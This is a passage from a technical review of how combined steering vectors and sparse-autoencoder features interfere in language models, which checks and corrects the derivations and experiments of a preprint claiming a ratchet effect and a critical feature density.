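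When an SAE shows an unexpected feature after steering, its one-step encoder may be partly responsible. The model's later layers might separate the features better, since several layers together could do a multi-step calculation. Nobody has shown that they do this for steered activations, and Vompa calls the connection to how language models work speculative.

### When overlap helps

Overlap can also be useful to a network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of text. Each word is one feature, so its true value is known. The networks assigned similar directions to words that occur together. The presence of "December" therefore adds to the reading for "Christmas", which is often right because the two words tend to appear in the same passages.

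In these networks, the reading for feature i before the bias and rectification is

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ

where wᵢ is its direction, not necessarily of length 1, and the sum runs over the other features. If wᵢ is shorter than 1, the feature's own term gives only part of its value, and the overlapping features can supply the rest. When correlations confine the feature values to no more dimensions than the layer has, a linear network can do this exactly. Text only comes close to that condition, so some errors remain, and a ReLU with a negative bias can filter many of them out.

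Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement mainly in very narrow layers or with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Both conditions make it more likely because it needs less total weight than giving every feature a direction of length 1. One experiment used 12 features whose correlations form a circle, like those of the months. A ReLU network with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the circle. With six to ten dimensions, it put features in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference.

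For steering, this kind of overlap helps when the combination resembles what the model saw in training. Vectors for December and Christmas would reinforce each other, so each might need less strength than it does alone. Adding the December vector alone would also steer the text toward Christmas, which is interference if the text is supposed to be about December in Australia. Overlap helps less with unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", where the usual associations favor the wrong month. Steering is often meant for unusual combinations, since a prompt can usually produce common ones.

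### Checking a planned combination

The check starts by scaling each chosen vector to length 1 and making these the columns of a matrix V. The Gram matrix G = VᵀV then contains the cosine between every pair. If the vectors are added with strengths listed in α, the combined vector has component (Gα)ⱼ along chosen vector j and length √(αᵀGα).

Suppose the German and brevity vectors have a cosine of 0.3, and the planned strengths are 4 and 6. The push along the German direction is 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8, and the push along the brevity direction is 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2. The combined vector has length 8.1, compared with 7.2 if the two were at right angles. If the German vector began to break the text at strength 5 when tested alone, this combination is a risk.

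*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) computes pairwise cosines between vectors for four values in answers about climate policy, including accuracy and social justice. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vectors made from differences of activations had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. Most of these vectors came from comparing prompts with a persona to neutral prompts, so the effect of having any persona at all probably appears in all four. The weight vectors of linear classifiers trained to detect the same values had cosines below 0.20.

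Pan and colleagues summarise each matrix by its condition number, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. This is the ratio of the squared lengths of the longest and shortest vectors that can be made by combining the original vectors with coefficients of the same overall size. It is 1 for vectors at right angles. For four vectors with a cosine of 0.75 between every pair, it is (1 + 3 × 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 13, within the range of 11.3 to 16.4 that they found for activation differences. For the classifier vectors, the condition number was 1.75.

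A high condition number is a reason to test carefully, but it doesn't predict very well how steering will change the text. Pan and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct towards one value at a time and had language models judge whether the answers emphasised each value more than unsteered answers did. On this measure, 50% means no change. Their averaged activation differences, with a condition number of 24.4, scored 55.2% on the intended value and 49.4% on the others. The classifier vectors, with a condition number of 1.9, scored 55.5% and 49.7%. Strong geometric overlap came with no measurable increase in the other values. Correcting for the overlap did make steering more specific, so the geometry matters, but the problem was much smaller than the cosines alone would lead us to expect.

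One possible reason is that the vector that writes a feature can differ from the one that reads it. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the directions that represent "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a linear readout separates them perfectly because the vector that reads each feature is at right angles to the direction that represents the other. A Gram matrix of steering vectors contains only the inner products between the vectors that write the features.

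It also helps to check whether two properties share SAE features, because a shared feature receives both steering strengths. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) selects 20 features for each attribute, such as sentiment or topic, in diffusion language models. Of 42 pairs of sets, 20 shared no features. The average overlap was 1.1 features, and the largest was 5. Single vectors made from averages or classifiers overlapped more than these SAE sets.

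The next step is to project the combined vector v = Vα onto the whole dictionary. Dᵀv gives its inner product with every decoder direction, and Ev gives its inner product with every encoder direction. Ev is the more direct check on whether an SAE feature switches on, because it is exactly how much adding v changes each encoder output before the nonlinearity. The bias cancels in that change, so Ev avoids the error Mayne and colleagues found when people run a steering vector through the whole SAE. If the vectors enter at different layers, each needs its own layer's dictionary, and the calculation leaves out how the layers in between respond.

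If the decoder directions were random, their projections would have a standard deviation of ‖v‖/√n. For the German and brevity example at n = 4,096, this is 0.13, and the largest of 32,768 projections would be about 0.58. Inactive features with projections far above that are not due to chance. Splitting each projection into its k terms αᵢ⟨vᵢ, dⱼ⟩ shows how much each vector contributes. If one term makes up most of the total, that vector has the same side effect alone, and testing it individually should already have shown this. Several moderate terms with the same sign are more worrying, because testing the vectors individually would not reveal the problem, and every further related vector adds to it.

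Some of the features on this list will be desirable, such as other features for German text. For the rest, the next step is to examine what they respond to, then run the encoder on real activations from a range of prompts, with and without v, and record which features switch on. Whether a feature switches on depends on how far below its threshold it normally is, as well as on the size of the push.

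## Checking the claim that rectification makes interference accumulate

With random directions, interference grows only as √k because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Zhou argues that rectification disrupts this cancellation. A ReLU discards negative readings and keeps positive ones, so the remaining interference is positive on average. Zhou calls the resulting one-way build-up a ratchet. If the argument is right, combining features is riskier than expected from their cosines, because interference keeps growing inside the model.

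### The ratchet argument

Zhou starts with two sets of features, A and B, which might be some colours and some shapes. Let u_A be the sum of the decoder directions in A, each multiplied by its strength, and let u_B be the same for B. The interference on inactive feature j is then

X = ⟨u_A + u_B, dⱼ⟩

Lemma 4 gives the variance of X when dⱼ is a random direction. Leaving out small terms, Zhou states it as

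s² = σ₀² + 2μρ

Here σ₀² is the variance when u_A and u_B are at right angles, and μ is the typical size of a cosine between two dictionary directions, about 1/√n. The alignment of the two sets is ρ = ⟨u_A, u_B⟩. Related features tend to have a positive ρ, which raises the variance.

Theorem 5 adds the ReLU. If X is normally distributed with mean 0, the mean of ReLU(X) is

s/√(2π) = √(σ₀² + 2μρ)/√(2π)

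or about 0.4 standard deviations. Zhou calls this the drift. For random features ρ is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, with an average of zero. The proof of Theorem 6 claims that the positive values raise the drift by more than the negative values lower it, so that fluctuations in alignment increase the drift on average.

The formula for the drift is correct, but Zhou points out that rectification never pushes an inactive feature past a positive threshold β that it would not have passed anyway. ReLU(X) exceeds β exactly as often as X does, because a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The mean rises only because negative readings become zero, which also halves the mean square of the readings from s² to s²/2.

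Zhou also calls the system "super-additive to noise", meaning that fluctuations in alignment raise the average. A plain ReLU can't be super-additive in the usual sense, because ReLU(a + b) is at most ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) for any numbers a and b. So for any dictionary, the rectified interference from A and B together is at most the sum of what each causes alone.

### How much alignment raises the variance

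The proof of Lemma 4 leads to a different formula from the one in its statement. For any fixed vector u and a random direction dⱼ, the mean of ⟨u, dⱼ⟩² is ‖u‖²/n. Setting u = u_A + u_B and expanding gives

s² = (‖u_A‖² + ‖u_B‖²)/n + (2/n)ρ

where the first term is σ₀². Zhou derives the cross term (2/n)ρ correctly, then notes that μ is about 1/√n and "rescales" 2/n to 2μ. But 1/n is μ², so the replacement should have been 2μ². The stated cross term is too large by a factor of √n, which is 64 at n = 4,096.

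Suppose u_A and u_B both have length 1 and ρ is 0.15, which is about the size of the cosines Zhou reports among related features in a trained dictionary. The table shows the difference the error makes.

| At ρ = 0.15, n = 4,096 | Correct cross term, (2/n)ρ | Stated cross term, 2μρ |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in variance | 15% | 960% |
| Rise in drift | 7% | 226% |
| Chance that X exceeds 3σ₀ (0.13% at ρ = 0) | 0.26% | 18% |

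Zhou also derives an approximation in which alignment multiplies the chance in the last row by exp(β²μρ/σ₀⁴). With the stated cross term, this factor is more than 10¹⁸, and multiplying 0.13% by it can't give a probability. With the correct cross term, the factor is 1.96, close to the exact value of 1.91. So the "exponential" sensitivity to alignment is real but mild at this size of ρ.

The stated formula can give a negative variance. For random sums of length 1, ρ has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and σ₀² + 2μρ is negative whenever ρ is more than one standard deviation below zero. That happens in about 16% of cases. Zhou calls negative variances vanishingly rare and replaces them with zero.

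The correct formula for the variance is ‖u_A + u_B‖²/n, which is never negative. Alignment between u_A and u_B makes the combined vector longer, and interference on random directions grows in proportion to its length. The cross term can at most double the variance, and does so only when u_A and u_B are identical. Rescaling the combined vector to a fixed length removes this effect. This analysis does not cover an inactive feature that is close to both sets, which can receive much more interference.

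### Fluctuating alignment lowers the drift

Theorem 6 depends on the shape of the drift as a function of ρ. The drift is the square root of a quantity that rises in a straight line with ρ, and a square root is concave, meaning that each further increase in the variance adds less than the last. Its second derivative is

−μ²/(√(2π) s³)

Zhou carries the factor −½ through most of Equation 37 but drops the minus sign in the result, and concludes that the drift is convex. The next step uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average output of a convex function is at least its output at the average input. The inequality reverses for a concave function. With the minus sign restored, the drift is concave, so fluctuations in ρ lower the average drift.

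For example, suppose the variance is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The drift is then 0.282 or 0.489, with an average of 0.385. A steady variance of 1 gives 0.399, so the fluctuation reduces the drift by 3.4%. The claim still fails if we replace negative variances with zero, because with random features and the stated cross term, the average drift is about 10% below its value at ρ = 0.

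With the correct cross term, the direction of the inequality hardly matters for random features. At n = 4,096, the variance typically fluctuates by 1.6%, which lowers the average drift by about 0.003%.

Zhou's Theorem 6 gives a lower bound on the mean of ReLU(X)² as an infinite series. If X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s², the mean of ReLU(X)² is exactly s²/2. It increases linearly with ρ, so fluctuations in ρ that average to zero don't change its average value.

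### Adding a threshold

The argument works better with a threshold, which Zhou uses in part of the proof of Theorem 6 but not in the formula for the drift. A ReLU with a bias of −β outputs the amount by which X exceeds β, or zero if it doesn't. Write this as (X − β)₊. Its mean is

sφ(β/s) − βQ(β/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The second derivative with respect to the variance s² has the same sign as β² − s². The mean is therefore convex as long as the variance is below β², so fluctuations in the variance now raise it.

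| Variance of X | Mean with a plain ReLU | Mean with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.282 | 0.0000017 |
| 1.5 | 0.489 | 0.00287 |
| Average of these two | 0.385 | 0.00143 |
| Steady at 1 | 0.399 | 0.00038 |

With the threshold, the same fluctuation multiplies the mean by about 3.75. This restores the direction of Zhou's effect, but the effect isn't large in general, because a variance that fluctuates by 50% either way requires far more variation in alignment than random features have. Fluctuations of 15% raise the mean by about 26%, and the 1.6% fluctuations typical of random features raise it by about 0.3%. The threshold also removes nearly all the drift. At a variance of 1, the mean with β = 3 is about a thousandth of the mean with a plain ReLU.

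Anyone planning a combination has one particular set of features, with one value of ρ, so the alignment of that set matters more than averages over random alignments. Raising the variance from 1 to 1.15, as in the earlier example, roughly doubles the mean output above a threshold of β = 3. The threshold also makes real super-additivity possible. Two pushes of 0.3 each stay below a threshold of 0.5, but together they exceed it by 0.1. This happens once, when the reading crosses the threshold, and involves no build-up.

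Below the threshold, the same operation removes interference. Elhage and colleagues note that a negative bias makes small positive interference behave like negative interference, which a ReLU sets to zero. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove that this can work for many features at once. They represent the active features by a list x of zeros and ones, and read them back with

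ReLU(DᵀDx + b)

where b is a suitable bias. If the dictionary has low coherence and its directions cover the space nearly evenly, then with high probability the output is positive for exactly the active features. For random sets, this holds with up to order n/ln m features active on average. For dictionaries in which every pair of directions has the same absolute cosine, it holds for every possible set up to order √n.

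These results show that a ReLU can completely remove interference that is below the threshold. They don't guarantee that steering is safe, because every active feature in the theorem has the value 1, and a bias that removes the interference at that strength may be too small at strength 5.

### Where the rectification happens

Zhou rectifies the readings of dictionary features, but ordinary steering has no such step. Even if the steering vector came from an SAE, the model's activations don't pass through the SAE's encoder. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes an implementation in which the later layers process the steered stream like any other activation. Clamping does use the encoder, but as long as the SAE's reconstruction error is kept, the encoder only determines how much of the chosen decoder direction to add.

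Zhou's experiments on Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that handles images and text, don't fill this gap. To calculate the main measure, "spurious energy", Zhou passes the steering vector through the SAE's encoder and ReLU, then divides the size of the outputs for inactive features by the length of the vector. This measures how the SAE would encode the vector at the layer where it enters the model, but not what later layers do with it or whether the interference grows.

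The residual stream only adds vectors. In a ReLU transformer, rectification happens inside the MLP blocks, on neurons that each read a mixture of directions. The drift of 0.4 standard deviations appears only if a neuron's input would be exactly zero without steering. If the input is three standard deviations from zero, on either side, the average gain falls to 0.00038 standard deviations, because the neuron passes both positive and negative interference when its input is well above zero and blocks both when it is well below.

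The MLP's output weights determine where any remaining drift goes in the residual stream. If the neurons write in random directions, their contributions mostly cancel, so a positive mean in many neurons doesn't necessarily push the stream towards inactive features.

Zhou claims that interference would average out over depth in a purely linear network, unlike in the ratchet, but doesn't test this. Interference would average out only if each layer added a new, independent error. A steering vector's interference with feature j is one fixed number, and the residual connection carries it forward until some layer changes it. A linear network could therefore keep the interference indefinitely, so its persistence across layers would not by itself show that rectification is responsible.

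Testing whether interference accumulates requires measurements at several depths. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines one relevant measure, the change in the model's output scores per unit of perturbation, averaged over ten random perturbations added at a layer, each with 1% of the activation's length. A high value means that later layers amplify small changes. A test of the claim would also have to separate interference from the intended effect. One could add A alone, B alone and both together, then track at each later layer whether the readings of inactive features grow faster than those of the chosen ones. Zhou reports no such test.

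### Smooth activations

Many current models don't use ReLUs. Zhou conjectures that the ratchet persists with smooth functions such as GELU and SwiGLU, though the transition is softer, because the ratchet depends on the activation function's asymmetry rather than its sharp corner.

For GELU, this is partly right. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If X is normal with mean 0 and variance s², the mean output is

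s²/√(2π(1 + s²))

This is positive, so there is some drift, but for small interference it grows with the variance rather than the standard deviation. At s = 0.1, the drift is about 0.004, a tenth of the ReLU's 0.04. The drift is also concave in the variance, so fluctuations in alignment lower it here too.

SwiGLU differs because it multiplies a smooth function of one reading by a second reading, which can be negative. If both readings are normal with mean 0, the mean output is half their covariance, which can be positive, negative or zero. The asymmetry of the smooth function alone therefore doesn't make the output drift in one direction.

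A small experiment on suppressing features, rather than steering with them, also shows why results for ReLU should be rechecked with other activation functions. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained autoencoders that compress 16 features into four dimensions, then trained them to suppress one feature's output. They measured how well that output still ranked inputs with the feature above inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell from 0.85 to 0.50 with a ReLU on the output, but stayed at 0.85 with GELU, even though the output became about 20 times smaller.

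### Could MLP layers reset interference?

Zhou recognises a problem with the ratchet, which is that deeper models should collapse sooner if every layer adds drift. To resolve it, Zhou proposes that MLP blocks act as "Coherence Reset Operators". An MLP maps the stream to a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to n dimensions. Zhou cites Cover's theorem, which shows that patterns are more likely to be linearly separable after a nonlinear mapping into a higher-dimensional space. Zhou's hypothesis is that the hidden layer separates the wanted features from the interference and suppresses the interference, so each layer starts afresh. Zhou offers no experiment to test this.

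The proposal makes the original argument harder to test. Since the rectification takes place in the MLPs, the same blocks would have to both cause the build-up and remove it. Unless the theory predicts which effect is larger, it is consistent with interference either growing (the ratchet) or shrinking (the reset).

Two papers offer better theory for the reset than Cover's theorem does. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies ReLU networks that perform logical operations on features in superposition. Errors can grow exponentially with depth in its simple construction. Inserting correction layers prevents this, because each is a one-layer MLP that provably divides the interference by a large factor. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a related construction in which successive ReLUs remove two different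 kinds of noise. So a ReLU network can amplify interference or remove it, depending on its weights.

The proof by Hänni and colleagues covers features that are either on or off, with few on at once, and interference of at most about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adding three random features at strength 5 typically causes interference nearly nine times that limit, so a correction that works in normal operation might fail under steering. It is also unclear whether training produces correction layers like those in the proof. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on a small GPT-2 model in which small changes to an activation hardly affected the output, and call it weak evidence of error correction. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a trained toy network with internal codes similar to theirs, but leaves open whether deeper trained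 networks develop anything like the correction layers.

The closest evidence from large language models comes from *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these contributions had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written. Most of this opposition came from MLPs, which opposed both the attention block just before them and the previous layer's MLP. Scaling up one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, which suggests a direct response.

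This correction is selective. When Patrawala and colleagues used a linear approximation of the next layer, it cancelled some of the main directions in the previous layer's contribution almost completely and reinforced others by about half. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they didn't test this explanation or show that the cancelled directions contain interference. GPT-2 and Phi models lack the pattern, so a transformer can work without it.

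A reset could make steering less effective, because a layer that removes whatever doesn't fit the context might remove both the German vector and its side effects from an English conversation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering often needs large strengths. They found that the correction begins to weaken once the previous layer's contribution is more than doubled. If they are right, raising the strengths of several vectors to overcome the correction could also let more of their interference through.

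Results from diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes, are mixed on whether later layers shrink or amplify a change made earlier. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports that later layers corrected most of a perturbation added at layer 6, though extreme perturbations persisted. In another such model, *Steering Without Breaking* found that steering layers 5 to 7 shifted the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 for layers 9 to 11, and attributes the difference to later layers amplifying the signal. Both studies measured the property being steered, so neither shows whether interference on inactive features grows or shrinks.

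## Checking the claim of a critical number of features

The ratchet is Zhou's account of how interference builds up. The paper's main result, Theorem 11, gives a formula for γ*, the critical density γ above which control would collapse. Unlike the earlier estimate for random directions, this limit depends on neither the activation threshold β nor the steering strength. If Theorem 11 is right, lowering the strengths won't restore control when a combination has too many features.

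### Cones and their dimension

Zhou derives γ* from the geometry of convex cones. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. In a plane, one direction generates a ray, and two directions generate the wedge between them. Three directions 120 degrees apart generate the whole plane, because any vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of the two nearest ones. A vector's length does not affect whether it belongs to a cone.

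The polar cone of C contains every vector whose inner product with each member of C is zero or negative. In the plane, the polar of a ray is the half-plane facing away from it, the polar of a quarter-plane is the opposite quarter-plane, and the polar of the whole plane is the origin. If the directions that generate C represent inactive features, the polar cone is the region where none of them has a positive reading.

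Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, measure the size of a cone by its statistical dimension. Take a vector g of n independent standard normal numbers, find the point of the cone nearest to it, and average the squared length of that point over many draws:

sdim(C) = average of ‖Π(g)‖²

where Π(g) is the nearest point. For a line, a plane or any other subspace, this gives the ordinary dimension. A ray has dimension ½, because half the time g points away from it and the nearest point is the origin. A wedge in a plane with an angle of θ radians has dimension ½ + θ/π, so a quarter-plane has dimension 1. The dimensions of a cone and its polar always add up to n.

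Amelunxen and colleagues use this to predict whether two cones, randomly rotated relative to each other, share a ray. They probably do if their dimensions add up to more than n, and probably don't if the sum is less. At n = 4,096, the theorem guarantees the answer with 99% probability once the sum is about 440 above or below n. That margin grows only as √n, so it is a smaller fraction of n in wider spaces. Sharp transitions of this kind therefore exist, but this result doesn't show whether combining features produces one.

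### When a combination counts as feasible

In Zhou's Definition 8, the chosen decoder directions generate an active cone and the others generate an inactive cone. A combination is feasible if the active cone shares a ray with the polar of the inactive cone (the suppressed region), meaning that some mixture of the chosen features gives every inactive feature a reading of zero or less.

For example, five directions can be spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. If only the direction at 0 degrees is active, its neighbours at 72 and 288 degrees both have readings of 0.31, so the combination is infeasible. If the direction at 72 degrees is also active, the combination becomes feasible, because a vector at 36 degrees, halfway between the two, has negative readings on all three remaining directions.

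The same happens in any dictionary. Adding a feature to the chosen set enlarges the active cone. It also removes a direction from the inactive cone, which can enlarge the suppressed region but never shrink it. If the active cone and the suppressed region shared a ray before, they still do. Under Definition 8, adding features can therefore make an infeasible combination feasible but can't make a feasible one infeasible, so there is no density above which control collapses.

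Zhou uses the opposite condition in a figure caption and Appendix C, where a combination is stable when the active cone and the suppressed region do not meet. Under this condition, adding features does make stability harder, as the paper claims. But the condition is meaningless for steering, because a combination would be stable only if every mixture of its features gave some inactive feature a positive reading. The mix-up may come from compressed sensing, where recovering a sparse signal succeeds when two particular cones do not meet.

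### One feature already fails

Definition 8 also fails at the start of the range for a dictionary of realistic size. The suppressed region contains a non-zero vector only if all the inactive directions lie on one side of some plane through the origin (a hyperplane, in n dimensions). By Wendel's theorem, the probability of this for N random directions equals the chance of getting fewer than n heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is exactly one half when N = 2n and falls very quickly as N increases.

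Zhou's experiment has n = 4,096 and m = 32,768, so δ = 8. With one active feature, N is 32,767, and the coin would have to come up heads fewer than 4,096 times when we expect about 16,383. The probability of this is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰. The inactive directions therefore almost certainly generate the whole space, so the suppressed region is only the origin and a single feature is infeasible.

For a random dictionary of this size, the suppressed region reappears only when the number of inactive features falls to about 2n. At that point 24,576 features, three-quarters of the dictionary, are active, and their cone fills the whole space. So Definition 8 does have a sharp boundary, but it is at γ = 6, and the feasible combinations are above it.

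The condition is this strict because it has no threshold. Any positive reading on any inactive feature counts as a failure, even 0.001, and a random inactive feature has a 50% chance of a positive reading whatever vector one adds. In an SAE with a threshold of β = 0.5, readings this small have no effect. Including β in the condition would make it more realistic, but whether a vector satisfied the condition would then depend on the vector's length, so the acceptable vectors would no longer form a cone.

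Zhou links the collapse to the ratchet in a corollary labelled heuristic, arguing that the drift from rectification widens the inactive cone and so brings the collapse closer. This argument has a related problem, because at δ = 8 the cone already fills the space and can't widen.

### Solving for the critical density

Zhou gives two versions of the boundary. In the main text, it is where

sdim(active cone) + sdim(suppressed region) = n

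and in Appendix C it is where

sdim(active cone) + sdim(inactive cone) = n

The main text's condition and the appendix's are not equivalent, although the appendix says they are. The main text requires the active cone to have the same dimension as the inactive cone, while the appendix requires it to have the same dimension as the suppressed region. The appendix's reason is that the dimensions of the inactive cone and the suppressed region add up to n, but this means both conditions can hold only if the inactive cone has dimension n/2. For k ≤ n, k random directions generate a cone of average dimension k/2, so a dimension of n/2 requires about n inactive features, and at δ = 8 there are nearly 8n.

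When the inactive cone has dimension n and the suppressed region has dimension 0, the active cone has dimension n at the main text's boundary and dimension 0 at the appendix's. Zhou approximates the active cone's dimension by k, so the main text's version gives γ* = 1 and the appendix's gives γ* = 0. For random directions, k is twice the correct value, k/2, which Zhou gives in Appendix C before adopting k as a cautious upper bound. An upper bound could support a guarantee on one side of the boundary, but it can't locate the boundary.

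The explicit formula in Theorem 11, Equation 13, is

√γ* + √(2(δ − γ*) ln(1/Δ)) = 1

where Δ is a "stability margin" and the appendix sets 1/Δ ≈ e(δ − γ*)/√(2π). At δ = 8, the left side is above 5.8 for every density between 0 and 1, so the equation has no solution. Zhou also defines the margin as 1 minus the square of a sum of two roots, the same sum that Equation 13 sets to 1. With that definition Δ is zero at the boundary and the logarithm is infinite.

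Equation 43, from which the appendix says the theorem follows, has the same form but contains

ln(e / ((δ − γ)√(2π)))

with δ − γ in the denominator instead of the numerator. At δ = 8 and small γ, this logarithm is about −2.0, and the formula takes the square root of about −32. Neither equation has a solution for δ above about 2.1. The SAEs that Khan and colleagues tested have expansion factors of roughly 5 to 32.

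Both formulas also add the square roots of dimensions, whereas the saturation conditions add the dimensions themselves. The square-root version is a stricter requirement. If two cones each have dimension n/4, the square roots add up to √n, but the dimensions add up to only n/2.

Some of these problems may be due to unfinished drafting. Zhou thanks "a bunch of people and funding agency" in the preprint's acknowledgments, and the main text refers to a "Reviewer Comment 2". No later version or published reply appears to exist as of October 2026. A revision could easily fix the inverted fraction, but correcting the direction of Definition 8 or supplying the missing threshold would need a new argument.

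Conic geometry does give a critical density for a different task, identifying which features went into a combined vector. Amelunxen and colleagues tested the compressed-sensing method described earlier on problems with 100 and 600 unknown values, running it 50 times for each setting. As the number of non-zero values rose, the method switched from almost always succeeding to almost always failing. For a random dictionary with n = 4,096 and δ = 8, their theory puts the switch at around 840 features, or γ ≈ 0.2. This limit applies to one decoding method, and nobody has shown that transformers use it. It also doesn't predict when generated text breaks down.

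### The CLEVR experiment

Zhou supports the theorem with an experiment on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects. A ReLU SAE trained on layer 16 of Qwen-VL-Chat had about 40 active features per token. Zhou ran 10,000 images through the model and looked for features whose activations correlated with labels such as the presence of a red cube. Zhou then checked the 20 images that activated each candidate most, which left about 500 features.

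For each k, Zhou drew k of these features at random and added their directions with strengths between 0.8 and 1.2. Zhou calculated the combined vector's "spurious energy", a measure of how strongly inactive features respond, and counted any value above 0.1 as a collapse. Each plotted point averages 50 trials. Zhou reports that spurious energy stayed below 0.001 at low densities and rose abruptly near γ*, and that the CLEVR features collapsed at a somewhat lower density than the theory predicts for random features.

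The experiment has only 500 features to draw from, so γ can't exceed 500/4,096, or about 0.12, and the experiment couldn't have found a transition above that. The text gives no value for γ*, predicted or measured. A separate simulation at n = 512 covers densities from 0 to 1, but Zhou doesn't state the size of its dictionary. The 500 features also probably don't represent 500 distinct concepts. CLEVR objects have three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. That makes 15 attribute values and only 323 different descriptions, even counting every partial combination, such as "small red" or "metal cube".

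The theoretical curve is a more serious problem. Zhou says the "synthetic random dictionary" baseline comes directly from Equation 13, but that equation has no solution at the value of δ used in the experiment, so it is unclear what the plotted curve represents. The comparison also lacks a real control, because nobody measured the same quantity with random directions in place of the CLEVR features.

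The preprint defines spurious energy inconsistently too. Equation 44 is the encoder-based measure described earlier, without the encoder's bias. The description of the protocol leaves out the encoder and applies the ReLU to the vector itself. For a vector whose coordinates are as often positive as negative, that removes about half the squared length. Projecting the rest onto the span of the inactive directions changes nothing, because they span the whole space. The result is about 0.71 for any number of features, seven times the level that counts as a collapse. (A third definition, in the theoretical part, is an average squared size with no division.)

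We can evaluate Equation 44 for a random dictionary whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. Each inactive reading has a mean square of ‖v‖²/n, where v is the combined vector. The ReLU halves this, and there are about δn such readings, so the spurious energy is about √(δ/2). At δ = 8 this is 2, again for any number of features.

A transition appears only if readings below a threshold are ignored. Zhou mentions an activation threshold of about 0.1 and a sweep of steering strengths up to 5, but Equation 44 doesn't include the threshold. The table gives the root-mean-square spurious energy for random directions with and without that threshold.

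| Features (k) | Density (γ) | No threshold | Threshold 0.1, strength 1 | Threshold 0.1, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 2.00 | 0.0002 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 40 | 0.0098 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

At strength 1, the energy is negligible for one feature and passes 0.1 at three. Ordinary threshold crossing produces this rise without cones or a ratchet, even though it resembles the abrupt rise that Zhou describes. The number of features at which the rise occurs also depends on strength. Multiplying all the strengths by 5 has the same effect on the readings as multiplying the number of features by 25, so at strength 5 a single feature is already far past the collapse level. A theory based on cones can't predict this, because cones ignore length. Repeating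 the experiment at several strengths would show which account is right. A constant critical density would support Zhou, but if it fell as the inverse square of the strength, the threshold would be enough to explain it.

The finding that CLEVR features collapse earlier is plausible, but Zhou's explanation is wrong. Features in the same category, such as two colours, had cosines of about 0.15, and Zhou argues that this correlation thickens the active cone. Positively correlated directions generate a narrower cone. The cone generated by two directions at right angles has a statistical dimension of 1, and a cosine of 0.15 reduces this to 0.95. Correlation raises interference by lengthening the combined vector, as it does for two aligned sets. If 40 features all had cosines of 0.15 with one another, their sum would be 2.6 times as long as the sum of 40 orthogonal features.

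Zhou introduces compositional collapse as a state of semantic incoherence but doesn't score any generated text, so "collapse" in the experiment means only that a calculated number passed 0.1. The significance test (p < 0.01) compares the measurements near the threshold with baseline noise. It supports an increase in spurious energy, but it doesn't show that the increase is sudden and can't connect it to bad output.

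### The evidence for "union failure"

Zhou presents the theory as an explanation for something other researchers had already seen. The preprint describes cases where one steering vector works but the sum of two makes the output drift, even after rescaling. It calls this "union failure" and cites two sources.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues added one vector at a time and mentioned combining vectors only as a possibility. They tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how the gap between the scores of the wanted and unwanted answers changed as they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5. On several sets, the vector shifted this gap in the wrong direction for nearly half the questions. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details,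 such as whether the wanted answer was option A or B, even though the training pairs were balanced.

Single steering vectors also fail on some prompts, so a combination can fail more often than either vector alone even if the vectors don't interfere with each other. If two vectors each work on 70% of prompts, independently of each other, both work on only 49%. Failures can be attributed to the combination only after accounting for this effect.

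The other source is a 2025 manuscript by Abreu and colleagues on conceptors, which are matrices that reshape an activation instead of adding a fixed vector to it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (October 2026) still lists it as an OpenReview manuscript. Postmus and Abreu, who both worked on it, had published a related comparison in 2024, *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*. On the language model GPT-J, averaging the steering vectors for two functions worked less well than combining two conceptors with a logical AND. This is evidence that simple vector arithmetic can be a poor way to combine two effects. But k is 2 throughout, so the result can't show whether there is a critical number, and the advantage may come just from using matrices instead of vectors.

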